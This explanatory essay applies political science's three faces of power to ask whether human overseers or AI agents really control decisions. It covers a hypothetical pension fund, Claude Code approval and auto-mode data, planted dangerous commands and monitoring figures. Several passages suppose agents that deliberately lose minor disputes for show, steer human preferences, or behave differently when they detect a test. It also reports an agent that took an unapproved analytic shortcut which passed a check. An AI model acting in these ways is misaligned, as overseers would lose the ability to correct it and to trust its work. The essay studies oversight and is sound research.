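# The Three Faces of Power as a Test of Whether Humans or AI Systems Rule

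## Formal authority, real power and three ways to look for it

Political scientists speak of three faces of power: winning open disagreements over decisions, keeping matters from coming up for decision, and shaping what other people want so that no disagreement arises. The scheme grew out of a debate that began in the 1950s over who governed American cities. Mayors and councils had the legal authority to make decisions, and the debate was over whether they actually made them. A similar question arises about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own for the people who own or employ them. People could keep every legal right over these agents and still have little say in what happens.

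A hypothetical pension fund has a board of nine people and a staff made up almost entirely of AI agents. The agents choose investments, draft contracts and write the budget. Under the fund's rules, the board must approve every proposal before it takes effect and may replace any agent at will. Last year the board approved 396 of the agents' 400 proposals. An outsider has to work out from the minutes who runs the fund.

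The minutes show that the board approved 396 of the agents' 400 proposals, but not whether the board or the agents hold real power. The agents may have learned what the board wants and propose nothing else, in which case the four refusals are rare mistakes about the board's wishes. The board members may be busy, or too impressed with analyses they cannot check, and would have approved quite different proposals just as readily. Or both sides may want a well-run fund and reach the same view from the same figures. A somewhat lower approval rate would not help much either, since agents that wanted the board to feel in charge could include a few proposals for it to reject.

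The board certainly has formal authority, the recognised right to decide, approve, veto or dismiss, whether or not that right affects what happens. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished this from real authority, the effective control over decisions, and argued that real authority depends on how information is spread through an organisation. They list overload and the urgency of decisions among the factors that affect how much real authority subordinates have. They were writing about human organisations, but nine people with 400 proposals to read are a fair example of overload. In their model, handing over real authority is also partly a trade, because the subordinate shows more initiative while the superior loses some control.

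Formal authority is hollow when its holder does not determine outcomes. Delegation alone does not make authority hollow. A board that lets its agents choose suppliers, and gets the investment policy it wants, still determines the outcomes it cares about. Hollow authority is familiar among humans. In *Basics of Studying Power*, the sociologist Domhoff warns researchers that people in leadership positions sometimes have only formal authority and no "real power".

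### Why the question arises for AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. According to the paper, these three systems serve people tolerably well today because people deliberately steer them, by voting, buying and striking, and because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers, for example, has to keep them reasonably content. If AI takes over the work, the systems no longer depend on people in this way. Deliberate steering weakens too, because people without wages have little buying power and people whom nobody needs to employ cannot strike effectively. Firms and states that insist on human oversight lose ground to those that do not. Losses in one system then spread to the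 others, as when companies use their economic power to shape legislation. Eventually humans can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way, possibly permanently, which the paper classes as an existential catastrophe.

Much of the legal order could survive on the way there. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder stage in which people stay rich through capital ownership or state payments while their part in economic decisions shrinks. Politicians still pass laws, but they turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, for drafting, and even for explanations of existing law. Owning capital may protect people less than they expect. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who points out that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position.

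All this is a forecast. It assumes that AI becomes a better substitute for human work almost everywhere, and it relies on analogies such as the oil state, whose government needs its citizens' taxes less and so can ignore them more easily. Even if the premise is right, the loss would be hard to detect, as the paper acknowledges. One measure it suggests is the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems. Computing that fraction would require deciding whether the pension fund's 396 approvals count, and nobody can tell from the minutes.

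### The quarrel over who ran American cities

Political scientists had met the same difficulty with human rulers. In 1953 the sociologist Floyd Hunter published a study of Atlanta, which he called Regional City. He concluded that a small group of leaders set policy there and that most residents had no voice in it. Three years later, in *The Power Elite*, C. Wright Mills made a similar claim about the whole country. He argued that the heads of the big corporations, the state and the military held positions that let them make the important decisions. As Lukes (2005) recounts in *Power*, Mills thought that holding such a position mattered more than whether its holder made a given decision.

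Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, found it astounding that neither man had examined a range of actual decisions. To show that an elite rules, he wrote in 1958, a researcher must find important decisions on which the elite and other groups want different things, and check whether the elite regularly gets its way. He also objected to Hunter's reliance on reputation. Hunter had asked local leaders which ten people, from a list of forty, they would choose to decide on a project for the city. Dahl pointed out in *The Concept of Power* that the leaders might have given different names for taxes, for schools and for bringing in a new industry. In that case, the city had several sets of influential people and no single group in charge. Dahl found roughly this pattern when he studied decisions in New Haven, and his position became known as pluralist.

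Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). They accepted the pluralists' criticisms of writers like Hunter, but argued that both camps had chosen methods that fixed their conclusions in advance. They wrote that power had two faces, and that the sociologists had seen neither and the political scientists only one. Stone (2006) stresses that the article offered a third way and did not defend Hunter's reputational approach. Steven Lukes pressed the criticism further in a short book of 1974. Bachrach and Baratz had come to hold that a researcher who finds no conflict, open or covert, must assume that people really do consent. Lukes questioned that assumption because power might have produced the consent.

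The three faces of power came out of this exchange. A person has the first face of power if he prevails in decisions when others openly want something else. This suggests a decision test, which is to look at who prevails when an observer knows that human and AI preferences differ. At the pension fund, the four refusals and what happened after them matter more for this test than the 396 approvals.

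The second face of power is keeping issues from being decided. A group benefits when rules, customs or fear of the response stop a grievance or proposal before anyone votes on it. To apply the agenda test for this face, an observer looks for issues and options that never reach the humans, and for who benefits from their absence. At the fund, the observer would want to see the investments that the agents considered and dropped.

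The third face of power is shaping what people want or believe, so that they never form a grievance. The preference test is whether the humans would want something else without the AI's influence. If board members came to favour a certain kind of investment only after two years of reading the agents' briefings, their sincere enthusiasm for it would not show that they were in charge.

The political scientists had human rulers in mind. They did not name the three tests or apply them to AI agents. The number three is not fixed either, since Dahl once showed how one might derive some 14,000 types of influence.

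### What power is and how to measure it

Dahl's 1957 paper also contains the definition from which many later writers start. A has power over B, Dahl proposed, to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. He then turned the idea into a number. Let *w* be something A does and *x* the response from B. The amount of A's power is

*M* = P(*x*, if A does *w*) − P(*x*, if A does not do *w*)

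His example is a student who has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the teacher asks him politely to read it, the chance doesn't change, and *M* is 0. If the teacher threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, and *M* is 0.98.

That is a concept of power, an account of what power is. A measure is a procedure for estimating power from evidence that someone can collect, and its results can be far from what the concept describes. Dahl and two colleagues tried to rank 34 United States senators by their influence over Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. The concept required a record of what each senator did before a vote, but no such record existed, so they used the votes themselves instead. Dahl recognized that a senator with no position of his own, who guesses how the majority will vote and votes with it, would rank at the top if he always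 guessed correctly. Dahl called such a senator a chameleon and remarked that in this case the Senate has power over the senator.

The pension fund's minutes have the same defect. For the Senate, Dahl worked out a quantity closely related to *M*, which is the probability that a measure passes when a senator works for it minus the probability that it passes when he works against it. We can extend this to the fund by putting the agents in the senator's place and the board in the Senate's. Dahl did not do so, since he confined power to relations among people, and whether a machine can hold power is a separate dispute. The minutes give 0.99 for the first probability but no value for the second, because the agents never argued against the measures they had proposed. An observer has to judge what would have happened if they had, and the three stories about the board lead to different judgements.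 The figures in the third and fourth columns are invented.

| Story behind the approvals | Board adopts a measure that the agents recommend | Board would adopt it if the agents argued against it | Agents' power over the board | What the agents would propose if the board wanted the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferential board | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | The same measures |
| Obedient agents | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 | The opposite measures |
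| Honest agreement | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 | The same measures |

Obedience and agreement look the same until the board changes its mind. Obedient agents then change their proposals, while agents that merely agreed with the board carry on as before and clash with it. No one learns which side wins until that clash happens.

The order of events is limited evidence of who has power. Dahl made it a condition of A's power over B that A act before B responds. He imagined a corporation whose president announces new policies and gets immediate compliance from his top officials, but investigation shows that the head of sales had suggested every policy to him first. The agents at the pension fund always move first, which seems to put them in the same position as the head of sales. But an agent that drafts only what it expects the board to like is a chameleon, so moving first isn't evidence of its power.

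The same ambiguity arose in a real case in New Haven. Mayor Richard Lee worked with a citizens' commission that neither initiated proposals nor vetoed his, and Dahl concluded that the commission was virtually powerless. Bachrach and Baratz answered that it might just as plausibly have been so powerful that Lee proposed nothing it would consider worth opposing. They did not show that it was this powerful, but argued that counting vetoes could not distinguish between the two explanations.

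Despite these problems with measures, researchers still need a concept of power to see where each procedure falls short. A theorist makes this argument in the imaginary dialogue that ends Dahl's paper. He is answering a strict "operationalist" who recommends keeping only the procedures, calling them Power 1, Power 2 and so on, and no longer pretending that they all measure one thing. The chameleon example supports the theorist, since nobody could call the senator's high rank a mistake without some idea of power apart from the ranking.

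The distinction also changes how one reads the quarrel over the cities. The political scientist Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, argues that the quarrel was always about how to measure power, and that Dahl's 1957 definition already covered all three faces. He seems right about the definition, since someone who keeps a proposal off the agenda, or changes what another person wants, also gets that person to act as he otherwise would not. By Baldwin's account, Lukes accepts this but thinks the definition is too broad to be the idea behind the New Haven research, because a concept of power should guide what researchers look for.

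On Baldwin's reading, the decision, agenda and preference tests for whether humans or their agents rule are three imperfect ways to detect the same thing, so an observer who finds no power with one test has not shown that there is none. Domhoff likewise treats power as an underlying trait that researchers infer from signs, much as physicists infer magnetism, and he recommends using several very different kinds of signs so that their errors cancel out. The errors of these three tests may not cancel out, because they can run in the same direction. If agents had shaped what the board wanted, there would be few disputes for the decision test to examine and few frustrated proposals for the agenda test to uncover.

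## Who won disputed decisions in New Haven

The decision test has clearer rules than the other two. Dahl worked out most of them in articles published in 1957 and 1958, then published a long study of New Haven, the city where he taught. He defined power as getting people to do what they would not otherwise do, and the word "otherwise" is central to the definition. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. The drivers all comply, but he has no power over them because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who makes drivers turn at a junction where they usually go straight does have power over them. An observer who recorded only orders and obedience would rate the two men as equally powerful.

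Dahl thought a statement that A has power over B was useful only if it also gave the base of the power (the resources A can exploit), the means by which A exploits them, the scope (what B does in response) and the amount. A president might use his standing with the voters as a base and a television appeal for higher taxes as the means. If the probability that the Senate raises taxes is 0.4 with the appeal and 0.1 without it, the amount of his power is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. That figure holds only for this kind of appeal and this kind of vote. The amount can also be negative, as in Dahl's example of a son who would otherwise stay at home on Saturday but goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn.

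Dahl's Senate measure combines two such amounts. Suppose a measure passes with a probability of 0.8 when a certain senator works for it, 0.5 when he does nothing and 0.4 when he works against it. His power as a supporter is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and his power as an opponent is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Dahl added the two, which gives 0.4. The middle figure cancels out, so the sum is just 0.8 − 0.4. This is convenient because a roll call doesn't record which senators did nothing beforehand. But the sum alone doesn't show that this senator is better at passing measures than at stopping them.

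### What would prove that a group rules

The 1958 article, "A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model", dealt with groups. Dahl argued that a researcher who says that an elite rules has to establish three things:

1. The suspected rulers are a well-defined group.
2. There is a fair sample of key political decisions on which this group wanted something different from any other group that might plausibly be in charge.
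3. The group regularly got its way in those decisions.

The first condition stops the researcher from adding people to the elite after seeing who won. Dahl worried about theories that no evidence could count against. If a town's visible leaders turn out not to rule it, a believer can say that hidden leaders stand behind them, and if those don't rule either, that still others stand behind the hidden ones. The second condition excludes decisions on which everyone agreed, since they would have come out the same way whoever was in charge. It also excludes a sample picked to suit the theory. The third condition requires that the elite win regularly, because any group wins sometimes.

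Meeting these conditions takes evidence that is hard to get. Domhoff (2007), in *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research*, complains that a researcher can seldom say with confidence who won a decision without historical archives or later revelations by insiders. Politicians have to keep several constituencies happy, so they claim credit for some decisions and obscure their part in others. He also recommends other signs of power, such as who gets most of what people value and who holds the key positions. But Dahl's conditions do not guarantee a pluralist result. By Domhoff's account, Clarence Stone later went back to Atlanta, used the study of decisions among other methods, and largely vindicated Hunter.

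### Counting initiatives and vetoes

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied New Haven to find out who governs when nearly every adult may vote but wealth, knowledge and access to officials are unequal. In 1957 the city's fifty largest property owners, most of them companies, made up fewer than one in 1,600 taxpayers but held nearly a third of the assessed value of its real property.

Much of the book examines whether the people who had the most of one resource also had the most of the others. Dahl found that they did before 1840, when a small patrician elite had the wealth, education, social standing and public offices. Industrialists then took over the wealth and many of the offices, while the old families kept their standing. Later, politicians from immigrant families with little money or status won office because voters liked them, and office gave them jobs to hand out and influence over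 government decisions. Dahl called the result "dispersed inequalities" because resources remained unequal but different people had different ones.

To find out who influenced decisions, Dahl examined urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. For each decision, he counted it as a success when a participant vetoed someone else's proposal or started one that eventually went through, and as a defeat when a participant's own proposal failed. He considered the participants with the largest share of all successes in an area the most influential there.

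The leaders in one area mostly did not lead in the others, and this was the main evidence for the pluralist conclusion. The mayor and his aides started the new programmes and then won support for them from business, Yale and the public. Businesspeople could often block a proposal that hurt their interests, but they seldom started anything. Dahl described the city as far from an oligarchy but also far from the political equality that democratic philosophers had hoped for.

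Adding up successes requires judging which ones are comparable. Dahl had noticed this problem in 1957. He could get ten students to sit an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left for New York, and the police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He saw no way to say whether he or the police had more power without first deciding how to compare exams with parking. A tally of successes has the same weakness, because stopping a school budget and starting a minor repair programme each count once. Counting the three areas separately reduced the problem but did not remove it, since decisions within an area also differ in importance.

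Applying the same count to the pension fund shows a more serious weakness. The agents started 396 proposals that went through and the board vetoed four, so the agents have 99 per cent of the 400 successes and the board has 1 per cent. The agents would have the same share whether they dominated the board or obeyed it, because whoever drafts most of the proposals gets most of the successes as long as somebody accepts them. The count also leaves out proposals that nobody dared to make, which was Bachrach and Baratz's complaint.

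Baldwin defends Dahl against critics who treated this tally as his whole view of power. Counting initiatives and vetoes was one of six working measures of influence in Dahl's book, and the critics paid relatively little attention to the other five. Dahl's definition of power was wide enough to cover the second and third faces, and he discussed cases of both in New Haven. He had already written about control of the agenda in a 1953 book with Charles Lindblom. Baldwin is persuasive about what Dahl knew, but an observer who counts only initiatives and vetoes will still run into the problems the critics described.

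Domhoff challenged Dahl's results in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, using new interviews, archives and the transcripts of Dahl's own interviews, which Dahl had shared with him. One dispute was whether the city's social and business elites were the same people. Dahl had listed 231 families that attended a debutante ball in any of three years and 238 people with large property holdings or important directorships. He found only 24 people on both lists. Domhoff defined the social elite by membership in any of three clubs and the business elite by the links between company boards and large law firms. Of the 319 local directors and law partners in his network, 56 per cent belonged to at least one of the clubs.

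Much of the difference comes from where each man drew the group's boundary, so Dahl's first condition is harder to meet than it looks. Even the larger overlap doesn't show who governed, because members of the same club can disagree about taxes. Domhoff's evidence on redevelopment is more damaging to Dahl's account. It includes a Yale trustee's lobbying for federal money and what Domhoff describes as total support for the programme from the Chamber of Commerce. One of the mayor's redevelopment officials told an assistant of Dahl's that nothing got done in the city without the backing of its largest bank, and the assistant noted that this sounded like a quotation from Hunter.

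The official's remark is one man's opinion, and Domhoff had been a party to this dispute for decades. But if Domhoff is right that business fully supported redevelopment, the mayor's success in starting it is little evidence of what would have happened if business had opposed him. By Dahl's second condition, redevelopment would not be a test of the mayor against business. That weakens the pluralist account of redevelopment without showing that business was in charge.

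### Chameleons and lucky winners

A chameleon like Dahl's senator can greatly distort a record of wins. Suppose a council considers 100 measures, passes 60 and rejects 40. A chameleon who always guesses the majority correctly backs the 60 and opposes the 40. Measures pass with probability 1 when he supports them and 0 when he opposes them, so he gets the highest possible score, 1.

Unlike the chameleon, who changed no results, another councillor takes her own positions and fights for them, and she may have changed several. She backs 50 of the measures, of which 35 pass, and opposes the other 50, of which 25 pass, so her score is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

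Dahl also described a satellite, who copies one powerful colleague instead of guessing how the majority will vote. He used Senators Hoey and George as an example, though he said he had no evidence that Hoey behaved this way. If George was the most powerful man in the Senate and Hoey always followed his lead, Hoey would rank as high as George without influencing anyone. In principle, a researcher can correct for this by treating chameleons and satellites as doing nothing, and counting only the occasions when someone tried to pass or stop a measure. That requires a record of what people did before the vote. Dahl had none for the Senate, and he doubted that other institutions would have one.

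According to Baldwin, Dahl made one major revision to his definition of power. In 1976 he followed his former student Jack Nagel and made A's preferences, rather than A's actions, the cause of the change in B's behaviour. This made it easier to allow for people who adjust to what they expect from others. It also shows that the Senate has power over the chameleon, since he would change his vote if the Senate changed its mind, but the Senate would vote as before if he came to want something else.

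Someone who takes sides early and lobbies hard may still win because other people want the same outcome. The political philosopher Brian Barry separated luck from decisiveness. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is the amount by which trying raises it. Suppose a developer wants the city council to build a car park, and the probability that it will is 0.8 if he does nothing and 0.9 if he lobbies. A tenants' association wants a clinic, and the probability that the council will build it is 0.1 if the association does nothing and 0.5 if it lobbies. The developer is more likely to get what he wants, but the association is more decisive, because its lobbying raises its chances by 0.4 and his raises his by only 0.1.

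Decisiveness is close to Dahl's *M*. Barry's idea of power also covers how a person would do if others turned against him. Suppose the council comes to dislike car parks and, left alone, would build one with a probability of only 0.05. If the developer can still raise this to 0.75, he was powerful all along but had not needed to show it. If he can raise it only to 0.1, he had merely benefited from the council's support. His success while the council liked car parks would look the same in both cases.

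The political scientist Keith Dowding took the distinction further. He argued that some groups are "systematically lucky" because the structure of society gives them what they want without their having to act. Capitalists are his main example. Elections and short time horizons keep politicians from moving to a socialist economy, so capitalists don't have to intervene to prevent it. Dowding wanted to stop researchers from assuming that whoever benefits must have arranged the benefit, or that someone must be holding the powerless down. He accepted that capitalists might also be powerful, which a researcher could test by looking at whether they can respond when someone challenges their interests.

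Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, reject this use of "luck". They argue that an advantage a group enjoys year after year is not luck in any ordinary sense. Politicians' chances of re-election depend on how capitalists invest, so capitalists constrain politicians just by carrying on their business, a point Barry had also made against Dowding. This constraint varies in strength between countries. Lukes and Haglund cite Scandinavia's income distribution and welfare provision as evidence that political choices, not fate, decide how much power capitalists have. They also deny that power has to be deliberate. In their view, investors who put strangers out of work by moving their money exercise power over them, even if they never think about it.

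The disagreement is partly about the word "power", but it affects what a researcher does next. Dowding offers a definite check, which is to wait for a challenge and see who can resist it. Lukes and Haglund agree that researchers must show that power is at work, not assume it, though they admit their broader notion makes this harder. They have the better argument about history, because a group that wins open fights can use its victories to change the rules in its favour and may then get its way without effort. Someone who arrived after the rules had changed would attribute the group's success to luck.

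The pension fund's board may be lucky. If its members and the agents reach the same view independently, the board gets the fund it wants, but not because of its wishes. If the agents' makers trained them to share their owners' aims, Dowding would presumably call the board's luck systematic. Whether the board also has power depends on what happens when it and the agents want different things.

### The 1958 conditions with AI agents as the suspects

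Dahl wrote his three conditions for human elites, but they apply to AI agents with little change. The claim to test would be that the pension fund's agents form a ruling group.

To meet the first condition, an observer has to specify which agents belong to the group before looking at who won. "The AI" is too vague, because the agents that choose investments and the agents that write the budget might run on different models, have different instructions and have different preferences. The fund may then have several competing influences, as New Haven did. Dahl inferred pluralism from finding different people at the top of each issue area. But if the agents in every area were copies of one model with the same leanings, a list of the leading agents would look pluralist even though one group prevailed throughout. The observer therefore needs to know which model each agent runs on, who instructs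 it and whether its preferences match those of the others. An agent's preference here can mean just the outcome it consistently works towards when it has a choice, whether or not it has anything like a human wish.

The second condition requires a list of the fund's key decisions and independent evidence of what each side wanted. The four refusals are a poor sample because they include only the disagreements that surfaced, and these may have concerned something minor, such as an office lease, rather than how much risk to take with people's pensions. The approvals don't help either, unless there is evidence that the board originally wanted a different result. Board members could provide that evidence by writing down their positions before they read the agents' briefings.

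The agents' preferences are harder to establish, because some of the agents may be chameleons. Dahl could not rerun a Senate vote with one senator's beliefs altered, but an operator can run a copy of an agent on the same task and tell it that the board wants the opposite. If the recommendation reverses, the agent was probably obeying the board the first time. If it stays the same, the agent has a preference of its own, and the decision may belong in the sample. The result is less reliable if the agent can tell that it is being tested. The observer also still has to find out how the board responds to the agent, which the rerun does not show.

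To test the third condition, the observer has to follow each dispute to its end. A board that rejects an investment in March has not prevailed if the agents bring it back in June under another name and the board approves it. The observer must also estimate what would have happened without the agents' efforts. Suppose there were 20 real disputes over key decisions and the agents got their way in 14, or 70 per cent. If falling markets or new regulations would have produced those outcomes 65 per cent of the time anyway, the agents' efforts added only 5 percentage points. If the figure without them would have been 20 per cent, they added 50 points. Neither side may win regularly, or the agents may win on investments and the board on staffing. Dahl's conditions would not support calling the agents a ruling group in either case.

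Agents that usually lose could still be losing on purpose to keep the board content. But an observer who treats every defeat as proof of hidden control has the kind of theory Dahl objected to. To make the suspicion testable, the observer can rank the disputes by their importance to the agents before learning the results. Agents that were giving up proposals for show would tend to lose the disputes that mattered least to them and win the rest.

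## Who decides when a human approves what a machine proposes

The decision test needs a record of proposals that one party made and another accepted or refused. Coding agents produce a great many such records. A programmer gives the agent a goal, and the agent reads files, edits code and asks for permission before it runs commands. Like the pension fund's board, the programmer can approve or refuse each request, but has only a few seconds to decide.

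### What users approve, interrupt and refuse

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervised Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but the user can turn on full auto-approve. Among people who signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20 per cent of interactive sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

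Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic takes this to mean that, with experience, people stop checking every step and start watching for trouble. It also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks and so have to help more often.

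Users can interrupt an agent without overruling it. Anthropic had its Claude model sort the reasons behind 500,000 interruptions. In 32 per cent of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrected something, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, users already had what they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. Only the first group looks much like disputes, and some of those users were just adding missing information. Even if every interruption in that group were a dispute, disputes would make up about 3 per cent of an experienced user's turns.

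Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents. They may read plans more carefully, or a plan may be more likely to differ from what they had in mind. By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had also reduced the number of prompts they saw at some point, either by bypassing permission checks or by telling Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

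The gap between plans and commands is consistent with Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It attributed to users about 70 per cent of the decisions on what to do, but only 20 per cent of those on how to do it. In Dahl's terms, the scope of the users' influence covers what gets built much more than how. But these attributions are weak evidence of who would prevail if the user and Claude disagreed. A user who picks one of three approaches that Claude has suggested presumably gets credit for a planning decision, and offering such a choice is the most common reason for Claude Code to pause.

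Other research gives reasons to doubt that approval means agreement. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, quotes one who often approves requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something". Another said that following the agent too closely would turn a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, those who found monitoring and interruptions more of a strain were also more willing to admit approving code they didn't fully understand. The survey can't show which comes first. Heavy supervision may wear people down, or people who understand less of the code may find supervision more of a strain.

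### Measuring the same approvals in two directions

Suppose an agent carries out 98 per cent of the actions that its user approves. It also carries out 3 per cent of those the user refuses, perhaps because it finds another route to the same result. By Dahl's measure, the user's power over what the agent does is

0.98 − 0.03 = 0.95

The calculation also works the other way round. Suppose the user approves 97 per cent of the actions that the agent recommends and 12 per cent of the other actions that come up. The measured power of a recommendation over the user is then

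0.97 − 0.12 = 0.85

All four percentages are invented, though one matches Claude Code's approval rate. Dahl did not apply his measure to approvals of this kind.

Both results can be high because the 0.95 measures how much the agent's actions depend on the user's answer, while the 0.85 measures how much that answer depends on the agent's advice. If advice affects actions only through the user's answer, an action is about 81 percentage points more likely to happen when the agent recommends it (0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 0.81). The user's veto nearly always works, but the agent's recommendations still predict most of what happens.

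This doesn't yet show that the agent is in charge. Suppose the user considered 1,000 actions and the agent recommended 500 of them. The user approved 485 of the recommended actions and 60 of the rest, which gives the 97 and 12 per cent above. These numbers could come about because the user always took the agent's word, or because the agent had no effect on the user but was good at picking actions the user would have approved anyway. In the second case, the 0.85 measures how good the advice is.

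To tell influence from agreement, an experimenter could take 1,000 similar actions and toss a coin for each to decide whether to label it "recommended" for the user. Both groups would then contain about the same share of good actions. If the label had no influence, the user would approve about 55 per cent of each group, since 545 of the original 1,000 were acceptable. If the user just followed the label, the approval rates would stay near 97 per cent for labelled actions and 12 per cent for the rest. If the rates were 60 and 49 per cent, the recommendation would add 11 points, and most of the original 0.85 would have been agreement.

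Without the coin toss, an observer might compare recommended and unrecommended actions that look alike in the records. This helps, but the user and the agent may both be responding to something the records leave out, such as a comment in the code. Only chance is sure to be unrelated to an action's merits. An accident can sometimes replace the experiment, for instance if a fault hides the agent's recommendations on random days.

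Random labels show whether advice moves the user, but not whether the user is wise to follow it. Someone who has checked an agent's work for a year and found it sound has a reason to defer, and might stop deferring if the work got worse. To test whether they would, researchers need to vary the quality of the proposals and include some that the user should refuse.

### Planting a bad request

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a test of this kind for financial firms. It argues that if a person's approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the firm's policy states. As evidence that approval is effective, it calls for records of how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. It also recommends planting materially wrong proposals to see whether reviewers notice, with a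 safeguard that stops those proposals from taking effect.

Anthropic ran an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command would not have run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the planted commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

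These testers could veto commands, but most approved the dangerous one they were shown. If they approved harmless prompts at the same 97 per cent rate as ordinary users, making a command dangerous lowered its chance of approval by only about 11 points, to 86 per cent. The comparison is rough because ordinary users and paid testers are different people. The testers may have cared less because none of their own work was at stake, but they may also have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Each tester saw only one planted command, and Anthropic published the results to justify a change to its product. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the drop over the course of a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

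In August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, an automated classifier reviews each action in place of the user. It blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment, so it may well be safer than review by the user. When it blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the approval prompts return. Auto mode removes most of the record that the decision test relies on. Users rarely see requests they could refuse, so an observer has to look for their influence in the tasks they set, the rules they write and the times they step in.

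### The research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The claim is about whole tasks rather than single commands, and it uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, at which AI works without any human in the loop. At level 3 AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. "Leads" refers to level 4, at which AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

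Anthropic reported no area of its research at level 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company calls the index a prototype and built it from internal work records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that, according to the company, the industry has no standard method for such measurements and using AI systems to assess AI-generated work carries its own risk. Some coverage made the claim sound stronger. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* described the work as "driven by" Claude, which suggests that Claude chose the direction.

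The index measures how much of the work Claude does and how closely people direct it. It does not show who would prevail if the researchers wanted to pursue one line of work and Claude's results kept steering them towards another. A research director who does none of the experiments may still decide what a laboratory studies, or she may just approve what her staff bring her. To tell which case a level 4 project resembles, an observer would need a record of disagreements between the researchers and Claude and how each ended.

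Anthropic's monitoring figures also don't show whether its AI agents did almost nothing a person would have objected to, or whether the monitors missed objectionable actions. In August, about 30,000 agents worked at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. According to Mint, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviewed activity afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human.

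### A right answer by the wrong method

People who supervise long tasks usually see a result and perhaps a summary, so a disagreement over how the agent reached the result may never come up. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (July 2026), Passi and Singh describe a case from their fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society. They observed a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The laboratory's norm was to compute an average for each fly and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group.

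That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the agent's answer fell within the tolerance the scientists had set and would have passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. Here they and the agent did differ, since the agent didn't use the method they wanted. Someone who checked only the output would have recorded another approval. By Dahl's rules, the agent's choice prevailed over a known human preference until the scientists looked at the method. But it was a minor win, and nothing suggests that the agent was trying to get its way.

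Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know what the system can and cannot do, can observe what it is doing and have real control over it. They write that a human loop can "exist formally while failing substantively". Just reading what agents write can be a burden. In another study they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The laboratory evidence is detailed but narrow. The laboratory's scientists tested agents as their job and had more reason than most users to read the logs, so ordinary users probably catch fewer such shortcuts.

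### When a credit score is the decision

Courts have had to decide a similar question about people who follow a computed recommendation. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and contest the result.

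The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the rule by having an employee sign every refusal. European data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in their 2018 guidelines, which require that the employee have the authority and competence to change the outcome. Someone who routinely applies a computed profile without actually influencing the result does not count.

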